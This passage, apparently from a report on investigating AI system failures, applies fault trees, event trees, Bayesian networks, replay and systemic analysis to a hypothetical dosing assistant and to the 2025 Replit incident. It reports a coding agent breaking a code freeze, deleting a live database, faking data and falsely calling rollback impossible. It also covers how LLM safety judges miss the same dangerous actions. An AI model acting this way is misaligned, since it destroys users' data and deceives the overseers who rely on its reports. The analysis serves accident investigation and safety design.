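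Analysts often add the probabilities of the cut sets, which here gives 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015. The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases where all three components fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this shortcut accurate when the basic probabilities are below about 0.1. A language model can easily fail more often than that on a hard task. If R and M each failed 40 per cent of the time and G missed half of the unsafe drafts, the shortcut would give 40 per cent, when the correct answer is 32 per cent.

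### Which component matters most

Importance measures rank the components by their effect on the top event. *Birnbaum importance* is the difference between the chance of harm when a component certainly fails and when it certainly works. For R, that is

0.05 − (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0495.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the fraction of the harm probability that comes from cut sets containing the component. For R, that is (0.02 × 0.05) / 0.00149, or 0.67.

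| Component | Failure rate | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Harm rate if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.02 | 0.0495 | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| M | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.0298 | 1 | 0 |

Birnbaum importance helps with prevention. Cutting R's or M's failure rate by one percentage point would prevent about five overdoses in 10,000 queries, while the same cut for G would prevent three. But the measure doesn't account for how often the component fails now, and G has more room to improve. Halving G's failure rate would prevent half of the overdoses, compared with a third for R and a sixth for M. The vendor should therefore compare the improvements it could make for a given cost.

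Fussell-Vesely importance is more useful for diagnosis after an overdose. In this tree, it equals the chance that a component failed, given that the patient was harmed. Before reading the trace, investigators know that G failed, and they should assume a 67 per cent chance that R failed and a 34 per cent chance that M did. It therefore makes sense to check the document store first.

These figures add up to about 2, so unlike Shapley values, they don't divide the harm. G's value of 1 doesn't measure the quality of the filter. A filter that missed one unsafe dose in a million would also score 1, because no overdose can happen without a miss.

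Investigators can also use the tree to test its assumptions. If the components fail independently at these rates, all three should fail together once in 100,000 queries, or in fewer than 1 per cent of overdoses. Yet all three failed in the clinic's first incident. One case could be bad luck, but the investigators should ask whether the failures were independent.

Rough failure rates are often good enough to rank components. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. Importance values also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more. The clinic's R and M differ by only a factor of two in Fussell-Vesely importance, so a modest error in their failure rates could reverse their order. According to the handbook, the largest source of error is often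 a mismatch between where the data came from and where the component is used. A model supplier's benchmark of healthy adults would be a poor source for M's failure rate in this clinic.

### When one fault defeats two components

Now suppose that G takes its dose limits from the same sheet that R supplies. Whenever the sheet is outdated, the limit is too high and G lets the unsafe draft through. The chance of harm becomes

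(0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0205,

nearly fourteen times the earlier figure. G now fails more often overall, at 6.9 per cent, but that explains little of the increase. If those failures were independent of R's, the harm rate would be only 0.0021. The increase comes almost entirely from G failing on the queries where R has already failed.

The minimal cut sets are now {R} and {M, G}, so an outdated sheet alone is enough to cause an overdose. Removing all of G's other faults would lower the harm rate only from 2.05 to 2 per cent. Giving G a separate source for its limits would bring the rate back to 0.149 per cent.

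If the filter company tested G with current sheets, it would still measure a 5 per cent miss rate and could miss this problem. An end-to-end test would reveal it more easily. In 1,000 queries, the vendor should expect one or two overdoses if the components fail independently and about 20 if G shares R's sheet.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They can put a known shared cause in the tree as one event that feeds several branches, and add an estimated term for shared causes they don't know. The usual estimate is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three backup components that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. If 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause, all three fail together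 about once in 100,000 uses, or 10,000 times as often.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often AI safeguards fail together, using 560 proposed agent actions that a safety check should have blocked, such as dangerous commands. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

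Pairing a judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4 per cent and the judge 10.5 per cent, and together they missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that independence would predict. Yang's formula for comparing such pairs is

number of equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two independent checks score 2. The two judges scored 1.32, and this judge and the rules scored 2.06. Yang does not claim to have established that the rules and the judge fail independently, because the sample was too small to rule out a moderate association. These figures also count a decision to send the action to a human as a successful catch, which is reasonable only if a human is available to review it.

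Importance measures can mislead when failures overlap like this. In the same study, adding rules lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent when escalations counted as misses. A fault tree that assumed independence would therefore have predicted fewer joint misses, but the added rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed together.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that a second language model is a weak backup. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed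 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

This is a reason for the clinic to check doses with fixed rules rather than another language model, and to supply the limits separately. If both M and G were language models, multiplying their miss rates would probably make the system look safer than it is.

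### Where language models strain the method

Failures can also coincide without a visible connection like the shared sheet, because some inputs are hard for both components. Suppose M and G make all their mistakes on one patient in ten, perhaps those with several interacting prescriptions. For these patients, M leaves out the kidney rule 10 per cent of the time and G misses half of the unsafe drafts. The averages across all patients are still 1 and 5 per cent, but the overall harm rate is 0.0059, about four times the original estimate, and every overdose happens in that group.

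Analysts can handle this with conditional failure rates and a separate calculation for each kind of patient. Fault trees have an INHIBIT gate for a failure that leads to the event above only under a stated condition. Choosing the right groups is difficult. Yang's rule set missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions in two collections of test cases and 52.9 per cent in a third, which covered cloud computing and other areas that its rules didn't target. An analyst would have had little reason to expect the third result from the first two.

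Possible failures are also harder to list for a model than for a valve. A valve may stick open or shut, but a model can produce an unsafe dose in countless ways. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts usually leave out human "errors of commission", in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting a step, because the possibilities are hard to bound or assign probabilities to. Most of a language model's errors are of this kind. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network in the same way. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change a model's failure rates.

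One solution is to define the failure by its result. The definition "M drafts more than 60 mg for this patient" covers every cause, and testers can count how often the failure happens. They will still miss rare failures. If 300 representative tests produce no unsafe draft, the true rate could be about 1 per cent. The problem is smaller after an incident, when investigators have a particular bad output to explain and don't need to list everything the model might have done.

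Failure rates are even less reliable when an attacker chooses the input. An attacker who finds a message that gets past both M and G can send it repeatedly, and the vendor can't predict the result by multiplying the two average failure rates. Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, so the good result for rules plus a judge may not hold against one. An analyst can estimate how often a specified attack succeeds and, separately, how often attackers will try it, but neither estimate covers an attack that nobody has thought of.

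As Leveson argues, harm can also happen without any component failing. If the model supplier and the filter company each leave the kidney rule to the other, both components meet their specifications and the patient receives 100 mg. The analyst can add "nobody is responsible for the kidney rule" to the tree, but this gap affects every such patient until someone corrects the specifications, unlike a random failure with a rate of 1 or 5 per cent. The analyst must also know about the gap to add it, so a fault tree can't replace the examination of contracts and handovers that CAST requires.

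### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting with an initial event and following the possible successes and failures in order. Each step has a probability that can depend on earlier steps, which makes a dependency such as the shared sheet easy to represent. These are the possible paths for the clinic when G takes its limits from R's sheet.

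| R's sheet | M applies the kidney rule? | G stops an unsafe draft? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | Not needed | 0.97020 | Safe |
| Current | No | Yes | 0.00931 | No overdose |
| Current | No | No | 0.00049 | Overdose |
| Outdated | Yes or no | No | 0.02000 | Overdose |

Event trees become unwieldy when they have many branches or when later components send information back to earlier ones. If an agent revises its draft each time the filter flags it, the tree could need a new set of branches for every attempt.

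A Bayesian network represents the dependencies more compactly. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly affect it. The network can update the other probabilities when new evidence arrives, which is particularly useful to an investigator.

In the original clinic system, where G has its own limits, the chance that M left out the kidney rule is 34 per cent after an overdose. If investigators find that R supplied an outdated sheet, that chance falls to 1 per cent, because the outdated sheet and G's miss are enough to explain the harm. If they find that the sheet was current, M must have failed. These probabilities help investigators decide what to check next, but they still need to read M's draft, because M can fail even when the sheet is outdated, as it did in the first incident.

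The network needs many more numbers than a simple fault tree. If M's failure rate depends on five yes-or-no features of the request, its table has 32 entries. Jackson and colleagues identify as obstacles the size of such networks and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. A detailed network filled with guesses may be less useful than a small tree with measured rates.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

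Published fault trees that include machine learning mostly concern vehicles, where engineers can describe the possible harms fairly precisely. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) builds one for an emergency-braking system whose proximity alert malfunctions. It treats insufficient performance by the learned component as a basic event, separate from random hardware failure. The probabilities are budgets, meaning the highest failure rates the design allows, so they don't show that the component meets those limits.

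*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the method to an underwater vehicle. The engineers first examined the flow of data and commands for possible deviations, such as a late or missing signal. They then traced how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. The paper suggests using the average performance of human divers or remote operators as the benchmark for acceptable safety. That would give the top event a target rate, but calculating the vehicle's actual rate would still require good estimates for the basic events.

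For general-purpose models, most of the work so far consists of proposals and expert estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attacks as Bayesian networks and takes some of the values from experts and language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compared expert and language-model estimates of how much certain AI systems would help attackers, and found the language model's substantially more pessimistic. The study described the model's estimates as internally consistent, but that doesn't make them accurate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes similar networks for deciding when a risk is too high. All three papers concern people who misuse AI, so their probabilities can't be used for a dosing assistant that makes a mistake.

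Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, come closer to the inside of a product. They trace a failure through layers such as sensors, data, computing and physical action, then calculate

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / control effectiveness.

Control effectiveness is the chance of catastrophe without the safeguards divided by the chance with them. This ratio was 1.53 for a simulated warehouse robot, so the safeguards reduced the chance of catastrophe by about a third. The final risk score was 2,563,283, which has no unit and which Karim and colleagues say is suitable only for comparisons. They ran 5,000 simulated failures using default values not calibrated against real losses. The simulation shows that the formula can be calculated for two very different systems, but it does not show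 that the formula predicts harm in either.

Regulators may expect more than this research can yet provide. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. After a workshop with 22 experts, they concluded that there was no consensus on what the state of the art is.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose giving up precise probabilities where there is little data. Assessors use the framework's workbook to place each risk in a broad band, often covering a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. For the clinic, bands that wide would distinguish the harm rate of 0.00149 from the 0.0205 that results when G shares R's sheet, but would be too coarse to show whether the vendor should improve R or M first.

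## One incident examined by all three methods

In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin, after he had told it to stop making changes. Replit's website lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. Nobody was hurt and the data was recovered, but the public record of the incident is detailed enough to show what replay, a fault tree and a systemic investigation would each reveal about it.

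### What is known and what is missing

Lemkin was building an app around a database of business contacts and posting about it almost every day. By 17 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and false reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. On 18 July he wrote that the agent had deleted the production database, which holds live data, the previous day. In the post, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he also complained that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes", periods when nobody may change the software. The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, by SaaStr's count.

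The freeze existed only as text. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, were to make no changes without explicit permission. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. But in The Register's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings follows a complaint about invented user records.

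When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent.

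Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development (Fortune, 2025). He did not name the command in the statement that Fortune quotes.

The model was probably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which powered the agent from May, according to Replit's changelog entry *May 23, 2025* (2025). But from 1 July, customers could switch individual requests to a more advanced model, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). heise online reports that Lemkin was apparently using Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Opus 4 by the time of the deletion, while The Stack reports that he used both. Replit's request logs could show which model issued the command.

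It is less clear that this command deleted the data. Its name suggests a "schema push", which makes a database's structure match the one described in the code. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such commands delete any data that no longer fits. But according to the agent, the database looked empty before the push. If the records were already gone, the push came too late to delete them, just as Billy's rock came too late to break the bottle. An earlier command or a test might have deleted them. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. Or the agent's query may have missed records that were still there, and the push then deleted them.

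The agent's explanation can't settle this, because it said "panicked" in reply to an angry customer and made a false statement about the rollback in the same exchange. The database's history would show when the records disappeared, and the command log would show what ran at that moment. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

### What replay and component swaps could test

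Replit already had much of what a replay requires. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a feature, launched in May 2025, that saved the code, the database and the agent's memory together at each checkpoint. Investigators could have restored the last checkpoint before the deletion and repeated the recorded steps up to the suspect command. They would have had to act quickly, because Neon, which hosted the databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days. The necessary state could have expired around 24 July unless somebody saved a copy.

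They would then continue the run many times under each of these conditions.

| What the investigators change | What it tests | Records or access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | How often the agent deletes the data again | Conversation, settings, exact model and harness versions |
| The query returns the real records | Whether an apparently empty database prompted the push | The original query and its result |
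| Another model replaces Sonnet 4 | Whether the choice of model mattered | Everything Replit sent to the model, including its system prompt |
| The freeze also appears in the system prompt | Whether the position of the instruction mattered | The same |
| An earlier harness | Whether a recent update contributed | Replit's old software |
| The agent works on a separate development database | Whether live records survive | Connection settings |
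| The platform asks before deleting data | Whether a confirmation step would have helped | Lemkin's answer, which investigators would have to assume |
| The agent can read Replit's recovery instructions | Whether it still calls a rollback impossible | The documentation as it stood in July |

The earlier harness belongs on the list because Replit's changelog entry *July 11, 2025* (2025), from the week before the deletion, announced an upgrade to how the agent calls several tools. No public evidence links that upgrade to the deletion, but swapping in the earlier harness could rule it out as a cause.

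Only Replit could run the whole set, and only if Anthropic still served the same version of the model. Anthropic might hold the requests it received, but it could not restore Lemkin's database. Lemkin had his conversation and project files, but not Replit's system prompt or harness. Outsiders could build an imitation with a similar app, a written freeze and a query that finds nothing, then count how often Sonnet 4 runs a push. That would be useful evidence of a tendency in the model, but it would not establish what happened on 17 July.

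As in the clinic's second incident, detecting a small difference between two models could take thousands of replays with each. The public record contains no deletion rates for any model, so the effect of choosing Sonnet 4 over another model is unknown.

Two of the comparisons need no sampling. If the development database had been separate, the agent's commands could not have reached the live records, whichever model was running. And if the push did delete the data, the loss would not have happened had the model obeyed the freeze, so its action was a but-for cause when compared with following its instructions. Using a rival model instead might have made no difference, because the rival might also have ignored the freeze.

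### The fault tree, with recovery as its own branch

Take "live records are deleted" as the top event. Three things must happen together:

1. A destructive command runs, because the model issues one despite the freeze (M) or because a test deletes data as a side effect (T).
2. The credentials in the agent's session reach the production database (K).
3. Nothing stops the command until a person confirms it (N).

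The structure is therefore

deletion = (M or T) and K and N,

with the minimal cut sets {M, K, N} and {T, K, N}. K and N appear in both, so removing either would have prevented the deletion even if investigators never found out which command was responsible.

K was part of the design, since heise online reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. N probably was too, because Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a deletion without warning. If both conditions were always present, the chance of a deletion equalled the chance that a destructive command ran.

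This makes the importance measures awkward to use. Leaving tests aside, the Birnbaum importance of M is 1, because a destructive command was then certain to delete live data. The importance of K equals the probability of M, which may be very small. An engineer who ranked components by this measure would work on the model first, but no one knows how to make a model obey a written freeze every time. Replit could, however, make K impossible for this kind of session by separating the databases.

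A confirmation step is less dependable than it looks in the tree. Madden describes database tools whose warnings include the option that overrides them, and agents that then use that option. In that case the model's error also defeats the safeguard, so M and N are not independent. A person may also turn off the confirmation requests. Fortune (2026), in its coverage of later accidents with coding agents, reports that some programmers let an agent act without asking because it saves time.

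Recovery needs a separate branch because deleting data and losing it permanently are different harms. The loss is permanent if the data is deleted and either no usable backup exists or nobody uses it. Here a backup existed, and Lemkin used it despite the agent's advice. Vanlightly's *Remediation* similarly distinguishes an agent that breaks something from one that also can't repair it. The two branches are not independent, since Lemkin got his recovery advice from the agent that had deleted his data, but the backup worked because it did not depend on that agent.

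This tree does not justify any figure for the model's share of responsibility. If M, K and N were all necessary, the Shapley value would give each of them a third. If the analyst treated K and N as a single component, "Replit's platform", the model's share would rise to a half, and the difference would depend only on that grouping. The model's share would be zero if a routine test had emptied the database before the model broke the freeze, and nothing public shows whether one did.

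### The systemic investigation

Investigators using a systemic method would ask why Replit's customers were working on live data. According to Plushcap's summary of a company post, sharing one database made changes simpler. Replit also knew that this arrangement was a problem. Plushcap's *May 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists a 15 May announcement, two months before the deletion, that Replit was introducing separate databases for development and production. Lemkin's app still had a single database in July.

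Public sources don't explain the delay. Semafor had earlier reported that Replit's staff had halved to about 65 people while its revenue grew fivefold in six months. That suggests a company under strain, but investigators would need internal plans and interviews to connect the staffing with the late fix.

Replit's agent had also shifted its business from software developers towards people who know very little about coding, Albergotti (2025) reported in *An AI coding company*. Professional developers routinely keep test data and live data apart, and would probably check that the two were separate. SaaStr wrote that "we never thought" of the possibility that they shared a database. Replit's marketing gave such customers little reason to worry. The company called itself "the safest place for vibe coding", and promised in an April 2025 post on its security features that customers need "never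 worry about losing your work again".

Under Leveson's CAST method, the controls and the feedback were both weak. Lemkin tried to control the agent with written instructions that no other part of the system enforced. He learned about the state of his project largely from the agent's reports, some of which he already knew to be false. On 20 July he announced another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

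An investigator should also ask why Lemkin carried on after the earlier violations. He had described the product as addictive, and The Register quotes him as saying he spent $607.70 beyond his subscription in three and a half days. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide explained that a rollback would restore the database. That is a fair criticism of his belief that the data was gone, but reading the rollback instructions would not have prevented the deletion. The agent lacked the same information, since Masad said it did not have access to the right internal documents.

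Replit's later changes show which weaknesses it could repair:

- On 21 July it launched separate databases in a test version for new apps.
- By 1 August the agent could consult the company's documentation, according to Replit (2025).
- It also introduced a planning mode in which the agent discusses work without changing any code, which PulseAugur lists among the company's announcements.

The company's current guide to Replit databases describes stricter controls. The agent can read live data but not modify it. When a customer publishes an update, the platform flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval.

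These repairs are good evidence that a safer design was feasible, but weaker evidence that the deletion prompted it, because Replit had announced the most important repair in May. Repairs can also create new problems. A rollback on Replit now leaves the database unchanged by default, and restoring live data takes a separate procedure, so a customer who remembers how Lemkin recovered his records could try the same rollback today and not recover their own data.

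SaaStr also objected that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze. The customer has to choose that mode, and in any other mode the freeze still depends on the model following instructions.

### Where the methods disagree about the model

All three methods identify the shared database as a cause, and none requires knowing which model was running. They also identify recovery as a separate problem with its own causes. These two findings were enough for anyone whose goal was to protect Replit's customers.

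The methods differ on the model's role. Component swaps could assign it a large share of the responsibility or almost none, depending on the replacement. In the fault tree, the model's action is one of three necessary events, if the push deleted the data. Systemic investigators tend to take the model's unreliability as given and ask why the company relied on it. Madden, who writes for the database-tool maker Prisma, takes this view furthest, calling such cases "tool failures" instead of agent failures.

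Madden has a product to sell, but the advice is sound for someone designing a database tool, who can't retrain the model. It is less sound as an account of causes, because a model that changes a system after clear instructions not to has a defect of its own. Replit's fix doesn't correct that defect, which could do damage in a product with different safeguards.

Other accidents don't show how far the model was to blame. Besides the Replit case, Madden links to reports of two deletions by Anthropic's Claude Code. All three apparently involve Anthropic's models, in two different harnesses. The models might therefore be at fault, but three widely shared stories don't show how often other companies' models delete databases, or how many people use each model.

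### Choosing a method

| | Replay and component swaps | Fault tree | Systemic investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Would the outcome, or its probability, have changed with a different component or action? | Which combinations of failures produce this harm, and how often? | Why did people and companies leave those failures possible? |
| Inputs | A restorable state, exact versions and a reference behaviour | The system's design, plus failure rates if the analyst wants probabilities | The timeline, contracts, internal documents, interviews and product history |
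| Output | A difference in the rate of harm, with its uncertainty | Minimal cut sets, probabilities and importance measures | An account of the contributing decisions, with recommendations |
| Cost | Hundreds or thousands of runs, plus the work of restoring the system | Hours for a sketch, much more to measure the rates | Often months; the NTSB took about two years over the Ford crashes |
| Typical error | The restored system differs from the original | The analyst misses an event or wrongly assumes independence | The analyst stops at a convenient cause, or overlooks a defect in the model |
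| Who can perform it | Usually the company that runs the product, with the model supplier's help | Anyone who knows the design, though the companies hold most of the rates | An independent body with access; outsiders can do part of it from public records |

Whatever the aim, someone should first save the evidence needed for a replay, because it disappears soonest. In Lemkin's case that meant copying the damaged database before the rollback replaced it, and copying the project within about a week, long before anyone could decide whether thousands of replays were worthwhile.

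For repair, a quick fault tree comes first, to find an event that appears in every cut set. When a fixed restriction can remove that event, as separate databases did for Replit, engineers can install the restriction and test it directly. Replay comes next, for changes with uncertain effects, such as a new prompt or another model. A systemic investigation can wait until the product is safe to use, but skipping it leaves the reasons for the delay in place.

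To prevent harm across many products, the systemic investigation should come first, because it can find hazards that don't appear in any single trace, such as a safety feature that a company has announced but not delivered. Fault trees then show how those hazards combine, and replays or ordinary tests provide the failure rates that would change which hazards take priority.

When the aim is compensation, the methods should be used in a different order. The parties should first agree on the exact loss and on each component's reference behaviour, then use replay to test whether particular failures caused that loss. A fault tree helps show where the causes overlap, and the systemic investigation supplies evidence of what each company knew and promised. Shares should be calculated last, if at all. heise online reported that Lemkin was to receive compensation for the incident, and a settlement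 between a customer and one company does not require dividing responsibility among components. The model's share would matter if Replit tried to recover part of the money from Anthropic. Replit would then have to produce records showing which model ran, what input it received and which command removed the data.

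## What developers must log

Most of the open questions in the Replit case are about facts that software could have recorded at the time. Nobody can recreate them afterwards, so developers have to decide what to log before they know what will go wrong. The methods for finding causes can help them choose, because each method fails in a particular way when a record is missing.

### The fields each method needs

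Investigators reading a trace need each component's input as well as its output. For a replay, they also need the state of the documents, databases and random numbers at the suspected step. To swap components, they need the exact version of everything that ran and a way to run it again.

A component's causal share depends on the reference behaviour it is compared with, so developers should keep dated copies of the specifications and of the contract terms that determine who applies the kidney rule. They should also log ordinary requests, because fault trees require failure rates. If the clinic keeps only records of overdoses, nobody can calculate how often the filter misses an unsafe draft.

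Kacianka and Pretschner suggest starting from a causal model of the system, which helps developers decide what to log. In the clinic, kidney function affects the correct dose, so the log must contain the test result that M received. The patient's phone number doesn't affect the dose, so developers can leave it out.

| Component | What to record | Question it answers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
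| Model | Exact version that answered, full input, output | Did M make the error or pass it on? | Supplier; the vendor has what it sent and received |
| System prompts | Full text and version of each, in the order M received them | Did M's instructions include the kidney rule? | Each company that adds one |
| Sampling | Temperature (how random the output is) and other settings, seed, position in the random sequence | Can a replay repeat the same draft? | Vendor for the settings it sends, supplier for the rest |
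| Retriever | Query, text returned, other candidates and their ranks, date of each sheet | Was the current sheet missing or ranked too low? | Vendor; the clinic for uploads |
| Tools | Every call, result and error, with the affected data before and after | Which action changed the data, and when? | Vendor or the tool's operator |
| Filter | Draft received, limit applied and its source, decision, version of the rules | Did G use a wrong limit or misapply the right one? | Filter company |
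| Human reviewer, if any | What the screen showed, decision, edits, time taken | Could the reviewer have caught the error? | Clinic |
| Serving software | Server, type of chip, software build | Did this request reach a faulty server? | Company hosting the model |
| Harness | Code version, retries, text it cut or added, every configuration change with its time and author | Did a recent change alter what a component received? | Vendor |
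| All of them | A shared identifier for the run, synchronised times | Which records belong together? | Every company |

Developers can easily log too little about the retriever. If the vendor keeps only the sheet it returned, investigators can't tell whether the right sheet was never uploaded or the search failed to find it, and a different company is accountable for each failure.

Developers should log which server ran the model as well as the model's product name, because a fault may affect only some of the servers, as in Anthropic's 2025 incident. For human approvals, the log should include what the reviewer saw. Recording only "approved" would leave a gap like the one in the Philadelphia Ford's record of its collision warning.

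### How much the inputs help

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what a reader of traces loses when the log contains only outputs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They collected the runs by placing a small program between each system and its model service to copy every request and response. The agents needed no changes.

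Researchers gave a language model different parts of the record and asked it to find the responsible component and the failing step. The metadata included the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| Record supplied | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

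Inputs and metadata together raised step accuracy from 0.17 to 0.30. Metadata alone added 2 points and inputs alone added 6, so most of the gain seems to require the inputs, and each is more useful with the other. With 220 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the total gain is roughly 5 to 21 points, so there is good evidence for the gain but not for how it divides between inputs and metadata.

Even with the full record, the reader missed seven in ten failing steps. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, so the difference between the first and last rows matters more than either figure. The reader also had the correct answer to each task. Step accuracy fell from 30 to 26 per cent without it, but investigators of an overdose would usually know the correct dose.

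Chen and colleagues also examined the older Who&When benchmark, which records agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of the failures in it. A log of outputs alone shows the order of events, but not the information each agent had when it acted.

Failures early in a run were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. Step accuracy was 8 per cent when the failing step fell in the first third of the run and 52 per cent when it fell in the last third. If a log kept only the end of each run, as the Ford cars' logs did, the early failures would be impossible to find.

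Letting the reader test possible causes by replay on a working copy of the system raised step accuracy only from 30 to 33 per cent, or about seven more runs correct. Better logs therefore helped more than replay in this study. But the labels follow the point-of-no-return rule, which identifies only G in the clinic's first incident, so a better score is not evidence that the reader found every cause.

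### Which archived runs can be replayed

A readable log may not contain enough information to replay a run. In their November 2026 study of 71 archived AppWorld failures, Liu and Lu could replay far fewer runs with the declared settings than when they reset the random numbers before every interaction. The archive recorded a seed but not enough about how the original program had used it, so Liu and Lu had to choose a reset rule themselves. They don't claim that the original program followed this rule.

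The missing information mattered most in complicated runs.

| Type of run | Replayable with declared settings | Replayable with random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| At most one login | 41 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Two or more logins | 1 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 20 or more interactions | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Several apps | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Each login created a credential with a randomly chosen expiry time, so one difference in the random sequence changed later messages. The categories overlap, and every run with several apps also had repeated logins, so length and the number of apps may not themselves matter. A developer who tests a logging system only on short, simple runs could still conclude that it works when it would fail on most long runs.

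In four runs, the replay with declared settings matched the archive's printed messages and final verdicts but produced different database contents, including different password-reset codes. Developers therefore need to save the database contents, or a fingerprint of them, as well as the messages.

They also need to save it at the right moment. The program that graded AppWorld runs could redirect the export function to a different database. If Liu and Lu had exported the data after grading, the number of replayable runs would have fallen from 42 to 35 with the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the reset. The original data was intact, and exporting it directly corrected all ten runs affected with the reset. After an incident, investigators should likewise copy the clinic's document store before anyone runs a diagnostic tool on it.

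These replays reran recorded code in one old version of a simulation, so no model had to make its choices again. In a product with a hosted model, a replay can differ from the original run for more reasons. To have much hope of a replay certificate for a single run, developers would need to record the random state at every step, where they control it.

### Three levels of record

Logging can support three kinds of work, with increasing demands. These estimates are for the clinic's assistant, assuming 200 requests a day.

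| Level | What the companies keep | What investigators can do | Storage for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Inputs, outputs, versions, decisions and times | Find departures from the specifications and list suspects | 3 GB |
| Replay | Also the state of the documents and data, and working copies of the software in use that day | Measure whether a correction lowers the chance of harm | 37 GB, plus one model version |
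| Swap | Also earlier versions, and the configuration needed to connect a replacement | Compare a component with its previous version or a rival | 61 GB, plus at least two model versions |

The first figure assumes 20 kilobytes for the patient's record, 10 for the dosing sheet, 8 for the draft and any reasoning, and 2 for everything else:

40 KB × 200 × 365 = 2.9 GB.

The system prompts add almost nothing because the vendor can store each version once. For replay, weekly copies of a 200-megabyte document store add 10.4 GB over a year, and monthly 2-gigabyte copies of the harness and filter add 24 GB. Keeping the previous year's releases for investigators to compare adds another 24 GB.

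Cloud storage commonly costs about two cents per gigabyte per month, so even the highest level would cost the clinic's suppliers less than $2 a month, excluding the model. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to keep a readable record. A large model might take up a terabyte per version, but that is still cheap to store, and one copy serves every customer. Keeping chips available to run an old version is expensive, and the supplier, which bears that expense, may prefer to retire the model.

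Agents need more space because the harness usually sends the whole history again with each model call. Suppose a run starts with 20 KB of instructions and makes 29 calls, about the average for Magentic-One in TraceElephant, and each call adds 8 KB. Storing every input in full takes

(29 × 20) + 8 × (0 + 1 + … + 28) = 3,828 KB.

Storing each piece of text once takes only 252 KB, about one fifteenth as much. The log must then list which pieces went into each call, and in what order. Otherwise it would not show a fault like the one in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, because the deleted text would still be in storage.

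### Linking records across companies

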